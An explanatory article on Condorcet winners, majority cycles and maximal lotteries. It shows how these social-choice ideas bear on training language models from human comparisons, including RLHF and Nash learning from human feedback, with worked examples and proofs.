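# Condorcet winners and the need for mixed strategies in preference aggregation

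## What does it mean for a response to beat all others by majority?

A Condorcet winner is an option that more than half of a group prefers to each of the other options, taken one at a time. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician and philosopher, although Ramon Llull had studied elections of this kind in the thirteenth century. The idea is part of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Some groups have no Condorcet winner because majority preferences can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so every option loses to another. One solution is to choose at random, with probabilities that come from a two-player game.

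The same problem arises in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models partly on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and the judges do not always agree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when the judges hold conflicting views, fitting a model to their choices is both statistical estimation and a way of aggregating preferences, as a voting rule is. The options here are the possible answers, usually called responses, to one prompt (the text a user types in).

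### From rankings to pairwise shares

Like much of voting theory, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each person ranks the n possible responses to a prompt from best to worst, with no ties. There are n! such rankings, so three responses allow six. The assumption is generous, since psychologists have long debated whether people's preferences are always this orderly. But it means that any inconsistency in the group's preferences cannot come from inconsistency in one person's.

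For two responses y and y′, the pairwise share P(y ≻ y′) is the fraction of people who rank y above y′. Everyone ranks one response above the other, so P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1. The majority margin is P(y ≻ y′) − P(y′ ≻ y), which equals 2P(y ≻ y′) − 1. A share of 0.6 gives a margin of 0.2, and swapping the two responses flips the sign of the margin. One response beats another when its share is above one half or, equivalently, when its margin is positive.

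Suppose five people rank three responses. Two people hold the ranking 123 (response 1 first, response 3 last), two hold 321, and one holds 213. Counting heads for each pair gives this table, in which each entry is the share of people who prefer the row's response to the column's:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1/2 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| **2** | 3/5 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| **3** | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/2 |

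The diagonal entries are one half by convention, because a response compared with itself counts as an even split. Response 2 beats both rivals by three to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. It would still come last in a vote on first choices alone, because only one person in five ranks it first.

A response y* is a Condorcet winner if P(y* ≻ y) > 1/2 for every other response y. Liu and colleagues call this a "Condorcet winning response". There can be at most one, because two would each have to beat the other. The size of each majority doesn't matter, so a response that wins 51 per cent of comparisons with each rival qualifies just as one that wins 95 per cent does.

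The table omits much about the population it summarizes. If a population splits evenly between the rankings 123 and 321, every pairwise share is one half. The same is true of a population spread evenly over all six rankings, although only the first is divided into two hostile camps. Most of the training methods that Halpern and colleagues survey take only the pairwise shares as input, so they cannot distinguish such populations.

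For part of their analysis, Liu and colleagues assume that no two responses tie, so no pairwise share equals exactly one half. This always holds when an odd number of people give strict rankings. For even numbers, they argue that a more precise comparison could always settle a tie without affecting the theory. This argument is more of a convenience, since two judges tie whenever they disagree. When ties occur, a response may be a weak Condorcet winner, which means that no other response beats it, though some may tie with it. A group can have several weak Condorcet winners.

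### A cycle made of consistent people

Suppose a population is divided into three equal groups. The first ranks the responses 123, the second 231 and the third 312. The first and third groups prefer response 1 to response 2, the first and second prefer 2 to 3, and the second and third prefer 3 to 1. Each of these majorities is 2/3 of the population.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
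| **2** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **3** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Every row contains a 1/3, so every response loses to another response and there is no Condorcet winner. This is Condorcet's paradox. A Condorcet cycle is a ring of responses in which each beats the next and the last beats the first.

Each person in this population has consistent preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) builds the same example from numerical scores. The first person scores the three responses 2, 1 and 3, the second scores them 4, 6 and 5, and the third scores them 9, 8 and 7. Each person's scores rank all three responses, yet 2/3 of the people prefer the first response to the second, 2/3 prefer the second to the third, and 2/3 prefer the third to the first.

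The cycle is possible because a different pair of groups makes up each majority. Each person agrees with two of the three comparisons in the cycle and disagrees with the third. Nobody with a strict ranking could agree with all three, because their own preferences would then be circular. The three shares around any three-way cycle therefore add up to at most 2, so the smallest is at most 2/3. The example with equal thirds reaches that limit, so it is as strong a three-way cycle as people with consistent rankings can produce.

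A cycle rules out a winner only among its own members. If someone wrote a fourth response that all three groups ranked first, it would beat the other three and win despite the cycle among them.

### The majority game

If no single response beats the rest, a random choice among them might at least hold its own. A lottery π gives each response y a probability π(y), and the probabilities add up to 1. To compare two lotteries, draw one response from each and ask a randomly chosen person which they prefer. The chance that the answer favours π is

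P(π ≻ π′) = Σ π(y) π′(y′) P(y ≻ y′),

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. If the shares form a matrix P, as in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), this is the product πᵀPπ′. In the three-group population, the lottery that gives each response a probability of 1/3 scores (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3 = 1/2 against response 1. The same sum gives 1/2 against response 2 and against response 3.

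Lotteries over responses, like responses themselves, cannot always be ranked from best to worst. Munos and colleagues take nine responses, numbered 1 to 9, where everybody prefers the higher number. One lottery draws evenly from {2, 4, 9}, another from {1, 6, 8} and a third from {3, 5, 7}. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with a share of 5/9. The lotteries cycle even though response 9 is a Condorcet winner. So it is not obvious that a population always has a lottery that nothing beats.

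In the majority game, two players each pick a response without seeing the other's pick, and each earns the share of people who prefer their own response to the opponent's. The two payoffs add up to 1, so this is a constant-sum game. Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, call it the Condorcet game and use it to define a randomised voting rule. A player can use a pure strategy, which always gives the same response, or a mixed strategy, which is a lottery that gives at least two responses positive probability. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy.

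With the five people above, both players can settle on response 2. Each then earns 1/2, and a player who switched to response 1 or 3 would earn only 2/5. In the three-group population, no pair of pure strategies is stable in this way. The best reply to response 1 is response 3, the best reply to 3 is 2, and the best reply to 2 is 1, as in rock-paper-scissors. If both players use the even lottery instead, every alternative earns exactly 1/2, so neither player gains by switching.

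What a player can expect to earn follows from the symmetry of the game. Since P(π ≻ π′) + P(π′ ≻ π) = 1 for any two strategies, a strategy against itself earns exactly 1/2. A player can always copy the opponent. So no strategy can guarantee more than 1/2, because the copy is among the replies it might face:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ≤ 1/2.

The same argument applies with the roles reversed. A player who knows the opponent's strategy can always get at least 1/2, so the min-max, in which the opponent commits first, is at least 1/2.

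Copying does not show that some strategy guarantees 1/2, and with pure strategies alone there may be none. In the three-group cycle, a player who has to name a response first can guarantee only 1/3, while a player who answers second can get 2/3. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that a strategy guaranteeing 1/2 exists once players may use lotteries. The theorem applies when each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set, and the payoff is concave in the maximising player's choice and convex in the minimising player's choice. Lotteries over finitely many responses form such a set (a blend of two lotteries is again a lottery), and the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, which satisfies both conditions. The max-min and the min-max are therefore equal. Since the max-min is at most 1/2 and the min-max is at least 1/2, both are 1/2.

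There is therefore a lottery π* with P(π* ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 for every lottery π′. If both players use it, neither can gain by deviating, so the pair is an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues also show that if two different strategies form an equilibrium, each of them forms one when paired with itself, so either can be called "an equilibrium strategy" without specifying the player. Voting theorists call such a strategy a maximal lottery. It guarantees only that, averaged over the population, it will at least draw against any rival. The people who make up the satisfied half can change from one rival to the next.

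### From human comparisons to a trained model

The standard way to train a language model on human comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, which assigns each response y a single score r(y), much as the Elo system rates chess players. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, under which the share of annotators preferring y to y′ is 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))). Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts a share of about 73 per cent. Developers choose the scores that make the recorded judgements most likely. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to raise the average score of its responses, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues describe the method as treating annotators as interchangeable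 and their disagreements as noise around a shared judgement. The three-group cycle is inconsistent with that description, because no scores can satisfy r(1) > r(2) > r(3) > r(1).

Nash learning from human feedback, or NLHF, does without the score. Munos and colleagues, a team based mostly at Google DeepMind, train a preference model that reads the prompt and both responses together and estimates the share of people who prefer the first. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best fit is the true pairwise share, cycles included. The language model then learns by competing: it writes one response, an opponent writes another, and the preference model's estimate serves as the reward. In the team's main algorithm the opponent is a blend of the current model and the one that training started from. The aim, apart from a penalty like the one in RLHF, is

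π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

the strategy that does best against whichever opponent is worst for it, and hence an equilibrium strategy of the majority game. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang and colleagues had already considered learning of this kind, and Munos and colleagues then took it up in a version with the penalty.

A language model is already a lottery over responses, so it fits into this game unchanged. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a distribution that depends on the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For a fixed prompt, the model therefore assigns a probability to every possible response, which makes it a strategy in the majority game. A cap on length keeps the number of responses finite,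 though enormous. A model that always returned the same text would be a pure strategy. Over many prompts, the objective averages the payoffs. If a developer could set the distribution for each prompt separately, the problem would split into one game per prompt, but this is an idealisation because a real network uses the same parameters for all prompts. The table of shares is also an idealisation, because annotators compare only a tiny sample of the possible pairs and the preference model has to estimate the rest.

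Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, the equilibrium can be a single response exactly when that response is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise it must randomise. They care about this because a model that always gives the same response to a question of opinion, however popular that response is, can shut out everyone who holds another view. This matters less when the question has a factual answer. In the three-group population, a model that always gave response 1 would give the 231 group its last choice every time. The even lottery gives each group its favourite a third of the time and its last choice a third of the time. Liu and colleagues describe this kind of mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences "without explicit regularization", that is, without adding a term to the training objective for the purpose. But the three groups are the same size, so none of them is a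 minority facing a majority. If nine tenths of the population share a favourite, that favourite is a Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium gives it every time and does not preserve the preferences of the remaining tenth.

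## Why does a majority-preferred winner make one response enough, and is the converse true?

A player in the majority game who always picks the Condorcet winner earns at least 1/2 against any opponent, and so has no reason to randomise. Liu and colleagues (accepted at the *Annals of Statistics*) prove that, without ties, a pure-strategy equilibrium exists if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. They also prove that when there is one, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose it every time.

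The theorem applies to the majority game without the penalty that developers add to keep a model close to its starting point. It requires only that the two shares for each pair add up to 1, so it holds even if individual people have circular preferences.

### With a winner

Let y* be the Condorcet winner and π any strategy. What y* earns against π is the average of its shares against the individual responses, weighted by their probabilities under π:

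P(y* ≻ π) = ½ π(y*) + Σ π(y) P(y* ≻ y),

where the sum runs over every response y other than y*. Each share in the sum is above 1/2. If π always gives y*, the total is exactly 1/2. If π gives any other response positive probability, the total is more than 1/2, so π itself earns less than 1/2. A player facing y* therefore can't gain by switching away from y*, which makes the pair (y*, y*) an equilibrium.

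For the five people from earlier, the winner is response 2. A strategy that gives responses 1 and 3 a combined probability of q scores 1/2 − q/10 against response 2, so putting any probability on the other two responses lowers the score.

The same inequality rules out all other equilibria. In any equilibrium both players earn exactly 1/2, since either could earn 1/2 by copying the other. If one player's strategy sometimes gave a response other than y*, the opponent could earn more than 1/2 by switching to y*, so the pair would not be an equilibrium.

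### Without a winner

If there are no ties, a response that is not the Condorcet winner loses to at least one other response. An opponent can therefore hold a player who always gives it below 1/2, as in the three-group cycle. If both players always gave it, either could earn more than 1/2 by switching to a response that beats it, so it cannot form an equilibrium with itself.

If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, both players must randomise in every equilibrium, even if their strategies differ. Suppose that π and π′ form an equilibrium, so that each earns 1/2. The player using π′ cannot do better by switching, so no strategy earns more than 1/2 against π. This means that π guarantees 1/2, and the same reasoning applies to π′. Any two strategies that each guarantee 1/2 form an equilibrium, because each holds the other to 1/2, a property called interchangeability. Each of π and π′ therefore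 also forms an equilibrium with itself. If either strategy always gives one response, that response must be unbeaten, and without ties an unbeaten response is the Condorcet winner.

This argument doesn't use the minimax theorem, which only establishes that some equilibrium exists. When there is no winner, the equilibrium has to be mixed, and without ties it must include at least three responses. If it included only two, one would beat the other, and a player who always gave the stronger one would earn more than 1/2 against the mixture.

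### What the theorem adds to earlier work

Liu and colleagues call it intuitive that one response is enough when a majority-preferred winner exists. They write that the converse "requires novel proof techniques", but their proof is only a few lines long. It starts from a pure equilibrium and uses interchangeability to find one in which both players choose the same response. That response must earn at least 1/2 against every alternative, and more than 1/2 because there are no ties. The paper's long, original proofs concern how often a winner exists.

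Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2011) had already proved the equivalence for all symmetric two-player zero-sum games in *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, published in 2012. In these games, both players have the same options and one player's gain is the other's loss. The majority game takes this form if the payoffs are majority margins instead of shares, so that a draw is worth 0. They show that a symmetric zero-sum game has a pure equilibrium if and only if at least one option loses to no other option. They call games without such an option generalised rock-paper-scissors games.

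Their proof is short. An option fails to form an equilibrium with itself only if some other option has a positive payoff against it. If every option fails, the game is a generalised rock-paper-scissors game, but if some option does not, that option is unbeaten and the game is not of that kind. Their earlier working paper, *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010), presented the result as a theorem with a longer proof. By 2011 they called it an observation and thanked a journal editor for suggesting the simpler argument.

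Liu and colleagues cite this result and correctly describe their theorem as stronger, because it also establishes that the equilibrium is unique. Duersch and colleagues allow ties, and with ties there may be several equilibria. But uniqueness follows from a single inequality, and voting theorists treat it as a standard property of maximal lotteries. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, mention without proof that maximal lotteries are Condorcet-consistent, meaning that the rule selects only the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. They credit the rule to a 1984 paper by Peter Fishburn.

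The theorem's contribution is mostly in how Liu and colleagues apply it. They conclude that Nash learning from human feedback will always find the Condorcet winner when there is one, if training reaches the exact equilibrium. They can also answer a hard question about training, whether the model will vary its answers to a prompt, by asking whether the people whose preferences it learns from have a Condorcet winner.

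### When responses tie

Liu and colleagues treat "generalised rock-paper-scissors game" and "no Condorcet winner" as equivalent in their setting, but the equivalence fails once ties are possible. A pure equilibrium then exists if and only if there is a weak Condorcet winner, a response that no other response beats.

This follows from Brandl and Brandt's definition of a maximal lottery. If M is the table of majority margins, a lottery p is maximal when every entry of pᵀM is zero or more. If p always gives one response, pᵀM is that response's row of the table. The lottery is then maximal exactly when the row contains no negative margin, which is the definition of a weak Condorcet winner. Brandl and Brandt therefore describe maximal lotteries as "probabilistic weak Condorcet winners".

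The simplest example has two people and two responses. One person prefers response 1 and the other prefers response 2, so every share is 1/2 and every strategy draws with every other. Every pair of strategies, fixed or randomised, is therefore an equilibrium. There is no Condorcet winner, but neither player has to randomise, and the theory gives no reason to expect a varied output rather than a fixed one. This limits what the theorem implies for Liu and colleagues' estimates of how often a winner exists with an even number of judges, because the absence of a Condorcet winner does not by itself rule out a pure equilibrium in those cases.

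There can be more than one equilibrium strategy even when only one response is unbeaten. Suppose that two people hold the ranking 132, one holds 213 and one holds 321. Response 1 ties with response 2 and beats response 3 by three to one, while response 3 beats response 2 by three to one. Response 1 is the only weak Condorcet winner, and always giving it is an equilibrium strategy. So is any strategy that gives response 2 up to half the time and response 1 otherwise. For example, an even split between the two earns ½ · ¾ + ½ · ¼ = 1/2 against response 3, and also earns 1/2 against responses 1 and 2.

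This example also contradicts a claim by Duersch and colleagues in the 2010 working paper that an option can replace an equilibrium option whenever it earns the same payoff. Response 2 earns the same against response 1 as response 1 does, but it isn't an equilibrium choice by itself because it loses to response 3. The corresponding passage of the 2011 text omits the claim.

Ties can also change how many responses a mixture needs. One proof by Liu and colleagues uses a population of four people with the rankings 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123. Response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 1, each by three to one, while 1 ties with 3 and 2 ties with 4. Every response loses to another, so every equilibrium is mixed, but an even split between just responses 1 and 3 is an equilibrium. Against response 2, for example, response 1 wins by as much as response 3 loses.

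These complications do not matter if there is a strict Condorcet winner. The uniqueness proof uses only the winner's own shares, so ties among the losing responses make no difference. The complications also cannot arise when an odd number of people give strict rankings. Brandl and Brandt cite a 1997 result by Laffond and colleagues showing that there is exactly one maximal lottery in that case, whether or not there is a Condorcet winner.

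### Cycles do not always force mixing

The three-group example might suggest that an equilibrium must be mixed whenever majority preferences form a cycle. Liu and colleagues consider this hypothesis and reject it with an example of four responses. Each entry is the share of people who prefer the row's response to the column's:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
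| **2** | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| **3** | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| **4** | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1. But response 4 beats all of them, so it is the Condorcet winner, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose it. A mixture of the other three earns at most 0.49 against it. Response 3 has the largest majority in the table, 0.54 to 0.46 over response 1, but it still loses to response 4. Without response 4, the cycle would leave no Condorcet winner, and every equilibrium would be mixed.

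The theorem describes a model that has reached the exact optimum. When the winner's majorities are as small as they are in this example, a model can fall just short of the optimum and still vary its answers considerably. A model that gave response 3 three times in ten and response 4 otherwise would score 0.497 against a model that always gave response 4.

Duersch and colleagues give an example with the same structure: rock-paper-scissors with an additional option that beats the other three. They use it while discussing a condition that guarantees a pure equilibrium in any finite symmetric zero-sum game that meets it. A game meets the condition if its options can be arranged in a line so that, whatever the opponent picks, a player's payoff rises to a single peak along the line and then falls. Rock-paper-scissors with the additional option has a pure equilibrium even though no arrangement of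 its options meets the condition, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The implication does hold in the other direction. If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove this by starting at any response and moving to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, and so on. Every response loses to another, so the path never ends. Since there are finitely many responses, the path must eventually revisit one, which closes a cycle.

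They also show that the responses must then include a cycle of exactly three. Suppose the shortest cycle has more than three members, so that a beats b, b beats the next member, and so on until the last member, z, beats a. If z beats b, then leaving out a gives a shorter cycle, which is impossible. So b beats z, and a, b and z form a cycle of three.

Every group without a Condorcet winner has a majority cycle. Counting cycles would still overestimate how often an equilibrium has to randomise, because many groups with a cycle also have a winner.

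### What randomising achieves

A group can choose a single response even when it has no Condorcet winner. Suppose that nine people rank three responses, four of them as 123, three as 231 and two as 312. Response 2 beats 3 by seven to two, 1 beats 2 by six to three, and 3 beats 1 by five to four. Voting theorists have devised many rules for such cases:

- Copeland's rule picks the response with the most pairwise wins. Here each response has one win, so the rule needs a tie-break, as it does in every three-way cycle.
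- The ranked-pairs rule accepts the majorities in order of size and skips any that would complete a cycle. It accepts that 2 beats 3 and that 1 beats 2, skips the narrow win of 3 over 1, and picks response 1.
- Schulze's rule compares chains of majorities, where a chain is only as strong as its smallest majority. Response 1 beats 2 with six votes, while the only chain from 2 back to 1 passes through 3 and includes a majority of five. Response 1 also has a stronger chain to 3 than 3 has to 1, so this rule picks response 1 as well.

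Five of the nine people would still prefer response 3. Changing the rule cannot solve this, because when there are no ties and no winner, a majority prefers some other response to whichever one the rule picks. In the majority game, randomising ensures that no rival has more than half the support on average, though it isn't needed to reach a decision. For these nine people, the equilibrium lottery gives responses 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 5/9, 1/9 and 3/9, and it earns exactly 1/2 against each of them.

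Voting theory offers another reason to randomise. Brandl and Brandt discuss population-consistency, which requires that if two separate groups would each select the same lottery, the two groups combined should select it too. According to them, Young and Levenglick showed in 1978 that no rule that names only a response or a set of tied responses can both satisfy this requirement and always pick the Condorcet winner. The conflict arises even with three responses and groups of at most nine people. Copeland's, Schulze's and the ranked-pairs rules all pick the Condorcet winner when there is one, so they violate population-consistency. Maximal lotteries satisfy both requirements. This could matter to a developer who collects judgements from separate groups of annotators and then combines them.

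But people see only the response the lottery draws, and each of the three responses loses to another. If the lottery draws response 1, five of the nine people prefer response 3. If it draws response 2, six prefer response 1, and if it draws response 3, seven prefer response 2. The ranked-pairs rule always gives response 1, which has the smallest majority against it, while the lottery draws response 2 or 3 with probability 4/9. Someone who mainly wants fewer people to prefer a different response to the one shown therefore has a reason to choose the deterministic rule here.

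The lottery is unbeaten only against rivals chosen without seeing the draw. This condition holds in the majority game, and it reasonably describes two models that answer the same prompt independently, with their results averaged over many attempts. It does not hold for a person who reads one answer and then looks for a better one, because for any response the lottery draws, that person could find another that most of the group prefers.

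## Which responses are mixed when there is no winner, and in what proportions?

If three responses form a cycle, the equilibrium lottery gives each one a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so a response's probability does not measure its popularity. With more than three responses, there is no such simple formula, and the lottery often gives some of them zero probability.

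### Three responses in a cycle

Suppose A beats B by a margin of a, B beats C by b, and C beats A by c. With no ties and no Condorcet winner, an equilibrium lottery must include all three responses. Let p_A, p_B and p_C be their probabilities.

No response beats an equilibrium lottery, and the lottery ties with itself. Its result against itself is the average of the results of A, B and C against it, weighted by their probabilities. None of these results can be better than a tie, but their average is a tie, so each of them must be exactly a tie. In margins a tie is 0, which gives one equation for each response:

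- Against A, the lottery wins by c when it gives C and loses by a when it gives B, so c·p_C = a·p_B.
- Against B, it wins by a when it gives A and loses by b when it gives C, so a·p_A = b·p_C.
- Against C, it wins by b when it gives B and loses by c when it gives A, so b·p_B = c·p_A.

The probabilities also add up to 1, so the only solution is

p_A = b/(a+b+c), p_B = c/(a+b+c), p_C = a/(a+b+c).

B's probability, for example, depends on the margin by which C beats A. If that margin is large, an opponent who gives C gains a lot whenever the lottery gives A. Only B beats C, so the lottery needs a high probability of B, relative to A, to cancel the gain.

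Suppose that twelve people rank the responses, three of them as ABC, four as BCA and five as CAB. A beats B by eight to four, B beats C by seven to five, and C beats A by nine to three. The margins are 4, 2 and 6 people, so the lottery gives A a probability of 2/12, B 6/12 and C 4/12, or 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The shares of first choices are quite different:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First choices** | 3/12 | 4/12 | 5/12 |
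| **Equilibrium lottery** | 2/12 | 6/12 | 4/12 |

C has the most first choices and the best average ranking, so a method that fits a reward would favour it. The lottery instead picks B most often, even though B loses to A by more than it beats C. When a population contains only these three rankings, a response's probability is 1 minus twice the share of people who rank it second. Three of the twelve people rank B second, so B gets 1 − 6/12 = 1/2. Five rank A second, so A gets 1 − 10/12 = 1/6.

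The lottery also stays the same if all twelve people reverse their rankings. Every margin changes sign, but the three equations have the same solution, so B still comes up half the time. Multiplying all the margins by the same number also leaves the lottery unchanged. A cycle with three margins of 1/3 and one with three margins of 0.01 both produce the even lottery, so you can't tell from the probabilities how large the majorities are.

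### The jump between a cycle and a winner

A small change in preferences can produce a large change in the lottery. Suppose that A beats B and B beats C, each by a margin of 0.2, while C beats A by only 0.01. The formula gives A and C about 0.49 each and B about 0.02. If A instead beats C by 0.01, A is the Condorcet winner and gets all of the probability. The share of people who prefer C to A has fallen only from 50.5 to 49.5 per cent, but about half of the probability has moved to A.

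If A and C tie exactly, there are many equilibrium strategies. None of them includes B, because A ties with C and beats B, so A would beat any lottery that had a chance of selecting B. Against B, a lottery over A and C wins by 0.2 when A is drawn and loses by 0.2 when C is drawn, so on average it at least ties if it selects A at least half the time. Any probability of A from 0.5 to 1 is therefore optimal, with the rest on C. The equilibrium approaches the even split as C's margin over A shrinks to zero, and it is A alone whenever A beats C.

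The payoffs do not jump this way. When C beats A by 0.01, a player who always gives A still earns 0.495 against C, the worst opponent for A.

### Which responses can take part

With more responses, the pattern of wins and losses alone rules some of them out. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, there is exactly one way to divide the responses into ordered groups so that every member of a higher group beats every member of a lower group, and each group is either a single response or a set whose members all lie on one cycle. In the earlier example, where responses 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle and response 4 beats them all, the top group is {4} and the next is {1, 2, 3}.

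The proof uses a cycle that is as large as possible. If a response y outside the cycle beat some of its members and lost to others, then somewhere in the cycle a member that beats y would come just before a member that y beats, and inserting y between them would make a larger cycle. So y must either beat every member or lose to every member. The responses that beat the whole cycle go above it, the others go below, and the same procedure divides each of those sets.

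The published proof has a gap because it enlarges the cycle one response at a time and stops when no single response can be added. Suppose x beats every response in the cycle, every response in the cycle beats z, and z beats x. Neither x nor z can be added alone, but adding both makes a longer cycle, with x before the original members and z after them. Starting with the longest cycle avoids this problem, so the theorem still holds.

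Voting theorists call the smallest non-empty set of responses whose members each beat every response outside it the Smith set. When there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member. Liu and colleagues prove that when there are no ties, an equilibrium strategy gives no probability to any response outside this set.

An equilibrium strategy π gives only responses in the Smith set. Suppose it sometimes gave others. If it never gave a member of the set, any member would beat it. If it sometimes did, an opponent could use only that part of π, with the probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. This opponent would tie on average when π gives a member, because both are then drawing from the same lottery, and would win when π gives any other response. The opponent would therefore score more than 1/2 against π, which is impossible in equilibrium.

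Membership of the Smith set does not guarantee a place in the lottery. Liu and colleagues give an example with these shares:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **2** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| **3** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **4** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 1, so all four are in the Smith set. But the only equilibrium lottery picks responses 1, 2 and 3 with probability 1/3 each and never picks response 4. Against this lottery, response 4 scores only (2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3)/3 = 4/9. Response 3 does as well as response 4 against responses 1 and 2 and also beats response 4, so a player gains nothing by choosing response 4 over response 3.

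### Why the number of responses is usually odd

The lottery in that example could not have included all four responses. In 1997, Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton showed that if every margin between two different responses is an odd whole number, there is only one equilibrium lottery, and it includes an odd number of responses. When an odd number of people give strict rankings, every margin counted in people is odd. Three people with the rankings 1243, 2341 and 3412 produce the shares in the table, so the result applies there.

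Every response in an equilibrium lottery ties with the lottery, so the probabilities solve a set of linear equations in which the margins are the coefficients and every right-hand side is 0. If the table of margins among these responses has a non-zero determinant, the only solution makes every probability 0, which is impossible because probabilities must sum to 1. The table has zeros on its diagonal and odd numbers everywhere else, and a table of this kind with k rows has an odd determinant when k is even. An odd determinant cannot be 0, so no equilibrium lottery can include an even number of responses.

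The same fact shows that there is only one equilibrium lottery. If there were two, a 50-50 mix of them would also be an equilibrium lottery, and both lotteries would solve the equations for the responses in the mix. The mix includes an odd number of responses, so leaving one out gives a table with an even number of rows and a non-zero determinant. This means the equations have only one solution whose probabilities add up to 1, and the two lotteries must be the same.

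More than one equilibrium lottery can exist when the number of people is even, but according to *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021), the margin tables that allow this form a negligible set among all possible tables. Adding one person with any strict ranking makes the number of people odd, which guarantees that there is only one equilibrium lottery.

These results weaken Liu and colleagues' suggestion that Nash learning could preserve preferences for every response. They base it on the fact that, if the winner of each pair is random, the Smith set almost certainly contains every response once there are many of them. But with an odd number of judges and an even number of responses, the equilibrium must leave out at least one response. Even when the number of responses is odd, a response in the Smith set can be part of the equilibrium but need not be.

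### Computing the lottery

For a larger table, a computer can find the lottery by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Let M(y, z) be the margin of y over z. The problem is to choose probabilities p(y) and a number v so as to

maximise v, subject to Σ p(y) M(y, z) ≥ v for every response z, with Σ p(y) = 1 and every p(y) ≥ 0.

The sums run over all responses y, and v is the lottery's worst expected margin against any single response. The largest possible v is always 0, which corresponds to the guaranteed share of 1/2. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) states the same problem as a contest with an adversary and notes that it can be solved exactly in time polynomial in the size of the table.

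For the twelve people, setting v to 0 gives the constraints 6p_C ≥ 4p_B, 4p_A ≥ 2p_C and 2p_B ≥ 6p_A. Combining them gives p_B ≥ 3p_A ≥ 1.5p_C ≥ p_B. The chain starts and ends with p_B, so every inequality must be an equality. Since the probabilities sum to 1, p_A, p_B and p_C are again 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

This calculation needs the margin between every pair of responses. A thousand responses have 499,500 pairs, and a language model can write far more than a thousand responses to most prompts. Nash learning therefore has to approximate the equilibrium through training. The linear program is practical when there are few options, such as AI systems that an evaluator wants to compare. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses it this way, with a lottery over models instead of responses.

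### From Kreweras to Fishburn

The mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed a version of the rule in a 1965 paper. According to Brandl and Brandt, his version used only the winner of each pair, not the size of the majority. Each response in a three-way cycle then gets a probability of 1/3, as it would in the example with twelve people. Felsenthal and Machover (1992), Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton (1993), and Fisher and Ryan (1995) independently rediscovered this version.

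In a 1984 paper, Peter Fishburn proposed the version that uses the margins themselves. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) credits Kreweras with introducing maximal lotteries and Fishburn with first studying them in depth. Later researchers rediscovered Fishburn's version too, including Ronald Rivest and Emily Shen, who presented it in 2010 as a voting system based on game theory.

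### The case for using margins

Both versions give an equilibrium of some game, so being an equilibrium is not enough reason to prefer one set of proportions to another. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig offered a reason for using margins in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015; published in *Econometrica* in 2016). They proved that, under mild conditions, maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies two consistency requirements.

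The first requirement is population-consistency, the earlier condition about merging two groups that agree on a lottery. Maximal lotteries meet it because margins counted in people add up when groups merge. If a lottery's expected margin against every response is at least 0 in each group, it is also at least 0 in the merged group.

Population-consistency rules out many other ways of weighting majorities. Brandl and Brandt consider a variant that cubes each margin. For the twelve people, the margins 4, 2 and 6 become 64, 8 and 216, so the lottery gives A a probability of 1/36, B 3/4 and C 2/9. The variant satisfies the other requirement but violates population-consistency, because the cubed margins of two groups do not sum to the cubed margin of the merged group.

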